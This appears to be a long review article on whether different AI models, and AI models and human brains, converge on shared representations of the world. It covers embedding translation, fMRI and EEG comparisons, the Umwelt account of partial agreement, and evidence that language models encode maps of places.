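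Koepke and colleagues thank Isola, the senior author of the original paper, for discussing their disagreements openly. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from the Swiss university where Gröger's team did much of its work, reports that the original researchers received the team's critique well. Maria Brbić, a member of the team, called their response "very constructive". These accounts come from the critics, and they don't show which of the critics' findings Huh and colleagues accept. Huh and colleagues had anticipated one of those findings in the original paper, where they proposed that alignment is limited between media that carry different information.

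### Shared attributes with different weights

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes a reason why items might have the same neighbours across models but different distances between them. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents an item by adding up vectors for its attributes. Each item has only a few attributes from a very long list. In this account, all good models learn the same attributes for each item, but each model has its own vectors for them, gives them its own weights and adds some noise.

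Suppose that Paris has the attributes "capital", "European" and "French-speaking", while Madrid is a European capital and Tokyo an Asian one. If the attribute vectors are perpendicular, the similarity of two cities is the total weight of the attributes they share. One model gives a weight of 0.1 to being a capital, 0.6 to the continent and 0.3 to the language. Another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4:

| Similarity to Paris | First model | Second model |
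|---|---|---|
| Madrid (capital, European) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tokyo (capital) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Montreal (French-speaking) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both models place Madrid closest to Paris, because it shares the most attributes with Paris. But they disagree on how much closer it is, and they rank Tokyo and Montreal in opposite orders. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that items that share enough attributes will be close together in every model if the noise is small and the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular. The disagreements between the two models suggest why fine-grained agreement could still fail, since many candidates in a dense gallery will share the same number of attributes with the query.

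The team tested this account with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They compared 30 representations of captioned images, from models of text, images or both. The sparse features usually agreed better across models than the original representations did, especially between different media. Subtracting each model's average vector also increased agreement for every pair. Among models that process text, agreement was higher for common English words than for rare ones, as expected if models estimate rare words with more noise.

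These results fit the account but don't establish that shared attributes cause the agreement. Sparse autoencoders have known flaws, and the team discarded features that were very common or very rare, which could affect the scores. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models have. Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that the co-occurrence table in Huh and colleagues' proof explains the agreement. A model's vectors have at most a few thousand entries, and nobody has shown that a table covering billions of items can be compressed that far.

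### Translation without paired examples

The best evidence for a shared geometry comes from models of a single medium, text. Embedding models turn a text into one vector, so that similar texts have similar vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that translates vectors from one embedding model into those of another without needing any text encoded by both.

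The task is like matching two maps that show towns as unlabelled dots, where each map shows different towns from the same country. One can match dense regions with dense regions and empty ones with empty ones. This works only if the dots form similar, irregular patterns on both maps. The square of four towns from the earlier example would fit onto itself in several ways, so nobody could tell which corner was N.

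Vec2vec learns to convert both models' vectors into a common space and back. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network misclassifies as genuine. The translator also learns to keep inner products about the same after translation, and to return a vector close to the original when it is translated into the other model's space and back. The team trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short texts, made up of search questions and Wikipedia passages.

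To test it, they translated a text's vector and looked for the closest match among 8,192 genuine vectors from the target model. In 20 pairings of five models, the closest match was the right text 82 to 100 percent of the time. Six pairings are weak evidence because they are between three models built on the same earlier network, BERT, and those models' vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation. In the other 14, the closest match was never the right text without translation, but with translation it was right at least 82 percent of the time.

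Results were also good for tweets but much worse for medical records with most pairs of models. When translating from Granite to GTE, the translator found the right record only 8 percent of the time. The two models may represent medical language differently, or the translator may not have learned to map that part of the space because its training texts included little medicine. Training is also unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result.

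Picking out one text from thousands requires detailed agreement. All of these models process text, so this is consistent with the results of Koepke and colleagues, who also found stable agreement within one medium. Jha and colleagues limit their strong version of the Platonic hypothesis to networks with the same medium and objective. Successful translation does not show that the original distances were equal, because vec2vec can stretch and bend the space.

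### Models of physical systems

Two studies extend the comparison to models that learn about physical systems. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. Each world model combined a different fixed vision model with a predictor of the same design, trained on simulated tasks such as steering through a maze or moving a rope.

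The team measured how similar each predictor's representations were to those of one that had performed well. When the vision models were transformers, similarity often started below that of the vision models themselves but mostly grew during training, so it did not come only from agreement already present in the inputs. With ResNet, an older type of vision network, similarity stayed low. The ResNet version was clearly worse at most tasks, but weak performance does not fully explain the low similarity. It solved the maze in 76 percent of trials, slightly more often than three of the transformer versions, and its representations were still the least similar there, so good performance on a shared task did not guarantee a shared representation.

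Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take chemical formulas as text, while others take the 3D positions of atoms. On small molecules, the representations of these two kinds of model were more alike than those of language and vision models in the 2024 study, although the measures differ. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate a model was, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model. A model's training data influenced its representations more than its design did.

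The team then tested the materials models on molecules unlike their training data. Agreement about close neighbours fell, but agreement on global measures rose. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that nearly all the models collapsed onto a representation with little information. For example, if each model encoded little about an unfamiliar molecule except its size, along with some random variation, all the models would place small molecules far from large ones. Their overall layouts would match, but the random variation would give each molecule different close neighbours from one model to the next.

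Two models can also get a high similarity score because both have missed the structure of their inputs. Shuffling the items would not remove this third source of similarity, because the models do respond alike to the same molecules. The score alone cannot show whether both models have learned the structure or both have missed it, so researchers also need to check what information the representations contain and how accurate the models' predictions are.

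## Comparisons between AI models and brains

Researchers can read every number inside an AI model, but they can record only a small and noisy part of a brain's activity. Comparing the two therefore takes extra steps, each of which can affect the result.

### From recordings to a brain score

Researchers record people's brain activity while they look at pictures, read or listen, and give the model the same material. The most common recording method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, and the signal lags behind their activity by several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields. Both follow rapid changes in activity but locate it less precisely than fMRI.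 Surgeons can also place electrodes directly on the brain's surface, but only in patients who need them for medical reasons.

Most researchers then fit an encoding model. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models and found that 22 had used this method:

1. Collect the model's vector and the brain's response for each stimulus.
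2. For each voxel, use most of the stimuli to find weights that predict its response as a weighted sum of the model's numbers.
3. Use these weights to predict the voxel's response to the remaining stimuli.
4. Correlate the predictions with the recordings. The average correlation is the model's brain score.

The usual way to find the weights is ridge regression, which minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

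where X holds the model's vectors, Y the brain's responses and W the weights. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

A brain responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus, and no model can predict this variation. Researchers use repeated recordings to estimate the highest score a model could achieve, called the noise ceiling. If half of a voxel's variance is noise, a model that explains 30 percent of the total variance has explained 60 percent of the variance that can be explained.

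The main alternative is RSA, which compares distances between items and so requires no fitted map.

### What the fitted map can hide

GPT2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token with 1,600 numbers, but one widely used experiment recorded brain responses to only 384 sentences. An encoding model for these data therefore has more weights per voxel than there are sentences. Without a regularization penalty, it could fit the responses to the training sentences perfectly even if the language model and the brain had nothing in common. Testing on new sentences guards against this, but the fitted weights can still change the geometry of the language model's representations.

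Suppose a model represents four cities with one large number for the country and one small number for the size of the city:

Madrid = (1, 0.1)
Toledo = (1, −0.1)
Paris = (−1, 0.1)
Chartres = (−1, −0.1)

In this model, Madrid is much closer to Toledo than to Paris. Suppose a voxel's response is 1 for big cities and −1 for small ones, so it responds identically to Madrid and Paris. The map can still predict the response perfectly by giving the model's main distinction a weight of 0 and a minor one a weight of 10. The perfect score therefore shows that the model and the voxel match in decodable content, but not that they match in geometry.

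A map that can only rotate the vectors would preserve their distances. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, compared the two kinds of map. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs during fMRI. The team compressed each person's visual responses into one vector per photograph, then tried to predict these vectors from a vision model or from another person's vectors. On 515 new photographs, they counted how often the prediction was closest to the vector of the right photograph:

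| Prediction | Rotation only | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| From DINOv2 to a person | 24% | 51% |
| From CLIP to a person | 23% | 44% |
| From an image classifier to a person | 29% | 41% |
| From one person to another | 88% | 89% |

Regression improved the maps for all three vision models but made almost no difference to the maps between people. People's vectors therefore seem to share a geometry that the vision models only partly match. The comparison is not quite fair, because the maps between people used at most 485 photographs, which left less data for regression's flexibility to be useful. The team also compressed every person's responses in the same way, which may have made them more alike.

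Bosch and colleagues point out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that models with very different designs and training predict brain data about equally well, especially when the map from model to brain is flexible. The models may have converged, or flexible regression may be extracting the same information from models that organise it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected something similar of networks that predicted the firing of mouse grid cells.

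### Size, training and other media in language models

López-Cardona and colleagues derived predictions about brains from the pressures toward convergence that Huh and colleagues had proposed. If models are converging on a representation that brains also have, then models should predict brain activity better when they are larger or trained on more tasks or more kinds of media.

Several studies in the review support the prediction about size. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size raised scores by about the same amount. Scores also rose with the amount of training data and with performance on other tasks. Two later studies also found that larger models scored higher.

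However, larger models also tend to have longer vectors, which give the regression more numbers to predict from. When Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same design and vector length, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar reversal for surprisal, a single number per word that measures how improbable the word is according to the model. Longer vectors can't give larger models an advantage in this test. It is therefore unclear whether larger language models are still becoming more brainlike, and a rising brain score isn't enough to show that they are.

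Better prediction of text doesn't fully explain the scores either. Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, brought a model's score close to its maximum. Further improvements in next-word prediction did not raise the score. Merlin and Toneva found that some agreement with the brain's language regions remained after they controlled for both next-word prediction and information about individual words.

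The evidence on training tasks is mixed. One study of 25 models found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on many kinds of written requests, raised brain scores by 6 percent on average. Another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. A third found that neither training models on moral reasoning nor training them directly on fMRI recordings consistently improved their match to brain activity.

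The review finds more consistent support for training on several media. For example, models trained on both video and sound predicted activity in language, visual and auditory regions better than models trained on either alone. However, another study found that combining media improved predictions in language and social regions but not in visual ones.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports convergence, though not uniformly. They classified the studies by judgement instead of pooling their results, because the studies used different data and measures. The studies are also not independent, since at least five used the same collection of recordings, the Pereira dataset, which has turned out to have a serious problem.

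### How far sentence length and position go

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on the Pereira data it appeared to explain all the variance that was not noise. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, too, may be optimised to predict the next word. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings.

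Earlier studies of the Pereira data, in which people read short passages of three or four sentences, had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. This often put one sentence of a passage in the training set and the next in the test set. Because fMRI signals change slowly, consecutive sentences tend to produce similar responses whatever they are about. Feghhi and colleagues built a set of predictors that encoded only which sentences belonged to the same passage and how close together they were. With random splits, these predicted the fMRI responses better than GPT2-XL did.

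The team then kept whole passages out of the training data. GPT2-XL now explained only 3 to 4 percent of the variance across voxels, without any correction for noise. To find out what lay behind even this modest result, they added simple features one at a time and calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL these features could also explain:

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
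|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Sentence length and position also explained why untrained models had done surprisingly well, a finding that had led some researchers to speculate that the transformer design itself is brainlike. The team represented each sentence by the sum of its token vectors. The values in those vectors averaged slightly above zero, so longer sentences had larger totals. The model also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, which makes sentences at the same point in a passage look alike. Length and position accounted for 98 to 100 percent of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained.

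The second dataset came from 97 electrodes on the surface of five people's brains as they read eight-word sentences. A word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82 percent of the brain activity that GPT2-XL explained. This position signal may reflect the brain building up the meaning of a sentence, but predicting it doesn't require a language model. In the third dataset, where people listened to stories, GPT2-XL predicted brain activity no better than chance.

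These results count strongly against using the brain scores from these datasets as evidence that language models and brains process sentences alike. They count less against the Platonic hypothesis. The second row of the table shows similar results with GloVe, which derives its word vectors from how often words occur together. Huh and colleagues' proof uses the same statistic. A brain and a model could therefore share a geometry of word meanings without combining words in the same way.

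All three datasets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features might add more in recordings with many hours of data per person. It is also hard to know what a good match would look like. Vision researchers could check whether successive layers of a network corresponded to successive stages of the visual pathway, but *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that the stages of language processing in the brain are too poorly understood for a similar check.

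### The shared part of vision models

Researchers can separate what vision networks have in common from what is peculiar to each. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, analysed more than 200,000 directions of variation in the activity of vision networks. The networks came in sets that differed in random starting weights, design or training task.

Each direction's universality score measured how well the other networks in the set could predict it, taken as the median correlation. Its brain similarity score measured how well fMRI responses from eight people viewing 872 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset could predict it, taken as the average correlation. Most directions scored close to zero on both measures, and a small group scored high on both. Few directions were shared with the brain but not with other networks.

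The correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61 for networks that differed in starting weights, 0.65 for those that differed in design and 0.68 for those that differed in task. Part of this correlation arises because strong directions are easier to predict from any source. When Chen and Bonner controlled for the directions' strength rank, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. The pattern also appeared when they matched directions one to one without regression, so the flexibility of regression can't explain it.

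Untrained networks also had directions in common, because they were all responding to the same photographs, but these directions were much less similar to the brain than those shared by trained networks. When Chen and Bonner kept only a trained network's most universal directions, fewer than ten of them, its similarity to the brain changed little.

This is the best evidence so far that the representations networks share with one another are also the ones they share with people. But the result may reflect the similarity measure as much as the brain. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that people's brain responses to natural scenes vary along thousands of directions, and that people share these directions once researchers align their responses. A measure dominated by the few strongest directions would miss most of what people share, and Koepke and colleagues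 found the same problem when they used CKA to compare models.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) finds a similar division in 162 vision models. The most universal dimensions mostly concern kinds of object, while the model-specific ones concern lower-level visual properties. The universal dimensions better predict activity in a macaque's visual cortex and people's judgements of similarity, but the model-specific ones contribute just as much to each model's geometry. The models therefore share an important part, but far from all, of their geometry with primates.

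### Changing one factor at a time

Existing models usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what makes one more brainlike than another. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of the vision model DINOv3, varying their size, amount of training and type of image. They compared the models with fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG recordings from four people.

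Training raised the model's average correlation with the fMRI data from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The score reached half its final value after about 2 percent of the training. The model came to match early visual areas first and took much longer to match prefrontal areas. In the MEG data, its early layers best matched the brain's early responses and its late layers best matched the later ones, with a correlation of 0.96. This order may come partly from the model's design, since it processes images in successive stages, as the visual system does.

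Size had a consistent but small effect. The average correlation rose from 0.096 for the smallest version to 0.107 for one with about 50 times as many parameters, mainly because scores rose outside the early visual areas. Larger versions have longer vectors, so Lin and colleagues' objection could apply here too.

To test the effect of experience, the team trained three versions of the same model on 10 million images each: one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brainlike with training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best, even in the first visual area of the cortex. Some of what a network learns is therefore useful for any kind of image, while some depends on training with images that show the world from a human point of view. The experiment can't show whether the difference would disappear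 with far more data.

### Translation between brains without shared pictures

If people's representations have the same geometry, researchers should be able to align them without knowing which responses belong to the same picture. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested this with a method similar to vec2vec, which translates between text models without paired examples.

They first trained a separate encoder on each person's data. Each photograph appeared up to three times, and the encoder learned to produce similar vectors for responses to the same photograph. They then grouped each person's vectors into clusters and matched the clusters of two people by comparing the distances between them. They calculated a rotation from these rough matches, used it to find better matches and repeated the process. The data used in this stage included no photographs that both people had seen.

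On the 515 test photographs, which all eight people had seen, the closest vector after translation was the right one 78 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent by chance. Combining all the pairwise rotations into one common space raised this to 82 percent. A common space requires the rotations to be consistent, so translating from Ann to Bob and then to Carla should give the same result as translating directly from Ann to Carla.

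Because the team allowed only rotations, this is a stricter test of geometry than the one with text models, where vec2vec could bend the space. But picking out the right photograph doesn't require accurate distances. One person's responses to the same photograph on different occasions matched almost perfectly by this test, yet the two tables of distances had a correlation of only 0.60. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test directly whether distances are preserved. They also don't yet know how much of the agreement comes from giving every person an encoder with the same design and training objective.

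Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, obtained a similar result with a different kind of encoder, trained on brain data alone. After they aligned two people's representations, a decoder trained on one person could reconstruct and caption the images the other was seeing, with most of its original accuracy.

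### Models trained on EEG recordings

In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 EEG models from five families, all trained on brain recordings. They gave the models brain recordings from six people watching three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. They then compared the models with one another and with vision and language models that had processed images and written descriptions of the scenes.

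Television scenes and EEG signals both change gradually, so two models can look similar just because each gives neighbouring moments similar vectors. Randomly shuffling the moments, as Gröger and colleagues did with captions, would destroy this smoothness and set the chance level too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one recording in time relative to the other, so that a moment in one might line up with a moment half an hour later in the other. Each recording kept its smoothness, but the contents of the two no longer matched at each moment.

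They measured a model's quality by how well a probe could read standard properties of the EEG signal from its vectors. Within each family, better models agreed more with models from other families, on both the neighbour score and CKA. The number of parameters did not consistently predict agreement. Better EEG models were also more similar to language models on CKA, but not consistently on the neighbour score. The results for vision models were weaker.

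Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for vision and language models, where the trend was stronger for the neighbour score than for CKA. Waehner and colleagues suggest that low-level sensory features determine which EEG moments are neighbours, while the overall geometry reflects meaning. They did not test this, and with only six people and 14 models, the pattern may not hold in larger samples. The agreement among EEG models is also weak evidence about the outside world, because they all learned from the same kind of signal and may have learned only its typical rhythms.

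### Partial agreement and the Umwelt

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but it can't see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that every system's representations suit its Umwelt, which depends on its surroundings, senses, goals, possible actions and resources. For an artificial network, the corresponding constraints are its training data, design and objective. Two systems should share representations where their constraints overlap.

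Under some constraints, a more detailed picture of the world is worse. An animal escaping a predator may need to react to a blurred shape before identifying it. Seeing the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would require a brain about ten times as large. A hunter that depends on sharp vision faces a different trade-off, so both animals can be well adapted and still represent the same scene differently.

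This account differs from universality mainly in how it explains disagreement. If all good systems approach one best representation, whatever they don't share should be error or noise. On the Umwelt account, many differences should be systematic and useful. Bosch and colleagues give three kinds of evidence:

- **Species.** Mantis shrimps have up to sixteen types of photoreceptor, whereas people have three for colour. Migratory birds can detect the Earth's magnetic field. Species that are closer in evolution also have more similar patterns of connectivity in their brains.
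- **Individuals.** People from different cultures can differ in which visual illusions they experience. Learning to read creates a specialised region in the visual cortex, and so can extensive childhood experience with Pokémon characters.
- **Networks.** Many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. Networks also differ from one another according to their training task, their depth and even their random starting weights.

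Differences between species are the strongest evidence against universality, but universalists can accept much of this evidence. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis already allows representations to differ when systems have different information or capacity, so neither a bee nor a small network is a counterexample. The differences between networks with different starting weights may even favour universality, because if unshared representations are noise, we would expect them to vary by chance.

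Universalists can reply more directly by citing Chen and Bonner, who found few directions that only some networks share with the brain. There should be many if particular designs or tasks made networks brainlike. Bosch and colleagues answer that such studies sample a narrow range of systems. People took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the networks, so all these systems have a largely human Umwelt. On this view, the studies have found one cluster of similar systems, and other clusters may exist.

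To decide between the two views, researchers would need to train networks under much less human conditions and see whether the networks' differences persist as they improve. Raugel and colleagues took a small step in this direction with satellite and microscope images, and the remaining gap fits the Umwelt account. But that account is hard to refute unless its supporters say beforehand which constraints matter and how much agreement they should produce. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, so partial agreement by itself doesn't distinguish the two views. Translation between people doesn't distinguish them either, because people share both a world and most of their constraints.

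### The missing hippocampal map

The studies above mostly concern the visual cortex and the language regions. Raugel and colleagues extend the comparison to prefrontal areas, and EEG picks up activity from across the scalp. None of the studies examines the map of places in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Their tasks would also be poorly suited to studying it, since participants lie or sit still while they view pictures, read or listen.

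Voxels would be a problem even in a navigation task. In the corridor example, at each position, exactly one cell in each module fires. A voxel that added up all the cells of a module would therefore have the same response everywhere, even though which cells fire specifies the position exactly. To compare a language model's map with the hippocampal one, researchers would need to record individual cells, as has been done in people with epilepsy, while the participants think about the same places that the model reads about.

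## Maps of places inside language models

A language model is much easier to record than a brain, because researchers can run any list of place names through it and save all of its activity. Since 2023 they have used such recordings to argue that language models contain maps of the world. In later studies, researchers have asked how much of the map was already present in word statistics and whether the models use it.

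### Reading coordinates off Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark recorded Llama-2's activity at the last token of each of their nearly 40,000 place names, fitted their probes by ridge regression and measured success on held-back names with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means a probe's predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average latitude and longitude, and a negative value means they are worse. The linear probes reached an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For places within the United States, R² was between 0.80 and 0.86. Within New York City it was only 0.22 to 0.36, which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, since most of the places on that list are obscure.

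Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes barely improved on linear ones (0.93 against 0.91 for the largest model). Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made almost no difference to accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it. A probe fitted without places of one type, such as buildings or natural features, could still locate places of that type, though with somewhat larger errors. Different kinds of place therefore seem to share one set of coordinates.

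To check whether the model held only a separate signal for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes on places from all but one country and tested them on the missing one. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error for its places from 0.07 to 0.16 on average. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates.

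They concluded that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They conjectured that the models use these ingredients for inference and prediction, but did not claim to have shown this.

### How far word statistics go

Barenholtz tested a possible alternative to a map, a collection of word statistics, by probing static word embeddings, including GloVe. He reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 using the same split of names into training and test sets and the same kind of probe. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors.

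He also looked for words whose GloVe vectors are more similar to those of place names the farther the place lies in a given direction. He found British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" to the east, "ucla" and "purdue" to the west, and "mozambican" and "dengue" to the south. For some words, similarity to a place name had a correlation of up to 0.45 with the place's latitude or longitude. Each word is only an indirect clue to location, but a probe can combine many of them.

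Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors involve no processing of context, but each belongs to one identified place. On the 5,984 test places that had such a vector, the results for latitude and longitude were:

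| Representation | R² | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² penalises large errors heavily, so Pythia must be more accurate than the entity vectors for most places but much less accurate for some. Llama-2 does better than both.

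Most of Llama-2's advantage comes from placing names in the right country. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. An R² of 0.91 for the whole world is therefore weak evidence that a model arranges places well within a country. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, because averaging removed more error than useful detail.

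The last column of the table isolates that detail. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what was left. A predictor that uses only the country scores 0 on this test. Llama-2 did best, but every representation did poorly.

A further test suggests that these correlations understate the information in the language models. A probe is fitted to reduce total error, and almost all the variation in coordinates lies between countries, so differences within countries have little effect on its weights. Barenholtz removed from the activity everything that a linear map could predict from the country alone, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. For Llama-2, the correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 on the full test set to 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, they were still 0.46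 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore holds a fair amount of information about where places lie within a country, and much of it can't be recovered linearly from the static vectors.

Barenholtz also held out whole continents. Predictions of the missing continent's coordinates were then less accurate than guessing their average, whichever representation was used. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the median longitude error for places in the Americas was 152 degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did better with a missing country, perhaps because its neighbours were still in the training data. But a missing continent is a severe test of any linear probe. Nearly all longitudes in the Americas lie outside the range of the other continents, so the probe has to extrapolate.

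These results show that accurate decoding, even of new names, can't establish that a model has gone beyond word associations, because fixed associations support much the same decoding. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The comparison also favors his entity vectors, because someone has already identified the place each one represents, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place from its name. The largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters, and he accepts that stronger ones may do more than sort places coarsely. His comparison covers only what a probe can decode, so it doesn't bear on experiments that change a model's activity and observe the effect.

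### Why text contains a map

Barenholtz's control treats word associations as the alternative to a map, but associations can themselves have the geometry of one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain when this happens. They assume that how often two words occur together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between the things they name:

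P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Under translation symmetry, how often two items occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them in time or space. Moving both items by the same amount doesn't change it, so April and June should occur together as often, relative to chance, as September and November. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) then also depends only on distance.

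A word-embedding model can't reproduce the whole PMI table with a limited number of dimensions, so it keeps the strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the items are evenly spaced and the symmetry holds, these patterns are waves. For the months, which form a loop, the vector for month m is proportional to

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), with θ = 30° × m

The first two entries go through one cycle a year, the next two through two cycles, and so on. If PMI decays exponentially with distance, the strength of each wave is

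aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. Suppose that PMI falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every three months between two words, so that σ is 0.5. The waves with one, two and three cycles a year then have relative strengths of 1, 0.32 and 0.15. The strongest pair of entries places the months on a circle, and the weaker ones bend this circle into further dimensions. (The formula is exact only for a large number of evenly spaced words, but twelve are enough to show the pattern.)

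Historical years don't loop back, so they form an open, rippled curve. Places vary in two directions and form a curved sheet. The theory also explains why a linear probe can read coordinates off a curved shape. Suppose places lie along a line from −1 to 1 and the slowest wave is sin(90° × position). Scaled for the best fit, this wave alone gives 0.57 for a place at 0.5 and 0.81 for one at 1. Adding a second wave, three times as fast, improves the estimates to 0.51 and 0.90. Each further wave makes the estimates more accurate, but accuracy improves more slowly in two dimensions, where halving the squared error takes about four times as many directions of activity, compared with twice as many on a line.

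States on a real map aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the patterns numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The strongest predicted patterns vary slowly across the country. The team found similar patterns in word embeddings, in text-embedding models and in a language model's internal activity. The agreement is qualitative, and the proofs cover only word embeddings. Language models also use context in ways that the theory leaves out. For example, the word "May" fits the circle of months better when the prompt makes clear that it means the month.

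The geometry doesn't depend on sentences that mention two of the items together. Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often words appear together in Wikipedia and deleted every entry that paired one month with another. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" didn't help. The words that Barenholtz found near eastern and western place names probably play the same role for geography.

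According to the theory, any model that learns how words occur together should form a map of places. The theory also suggests another possible explanation for why probes fail on missing continents. A probe may learn to add up waves so that they approximate a straight line over Europe, Asia and Africa, but the sum may not continue as a straight line over the Americas. Negative R² values on a missing continent are therefore compatible with a smooth but curved map.

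### Is longitude a line or a loop?

Longitude is a loop, like the months, but a coordinate system cuts it at the date line, where 180° east meets 180° west. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for signs of the loop in commercial embedding models, which return a vector for a text without giving access to their internal activity. They defined an axis, without training a probe, by subtracting the vectors of a few places at one extreme from those of a few places at the other. They then ranked all other places by how closely their vectors aligned with that axis.

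Using Google's text-embedding-004 and only two pairs of places to define each axis, the method ranked well-known sites by latitude and longitude. The rankings agreed fairly well with true latitude (a Kendall's τ of 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated) and better with true longitude (0.80). The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, possibly because the statue has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

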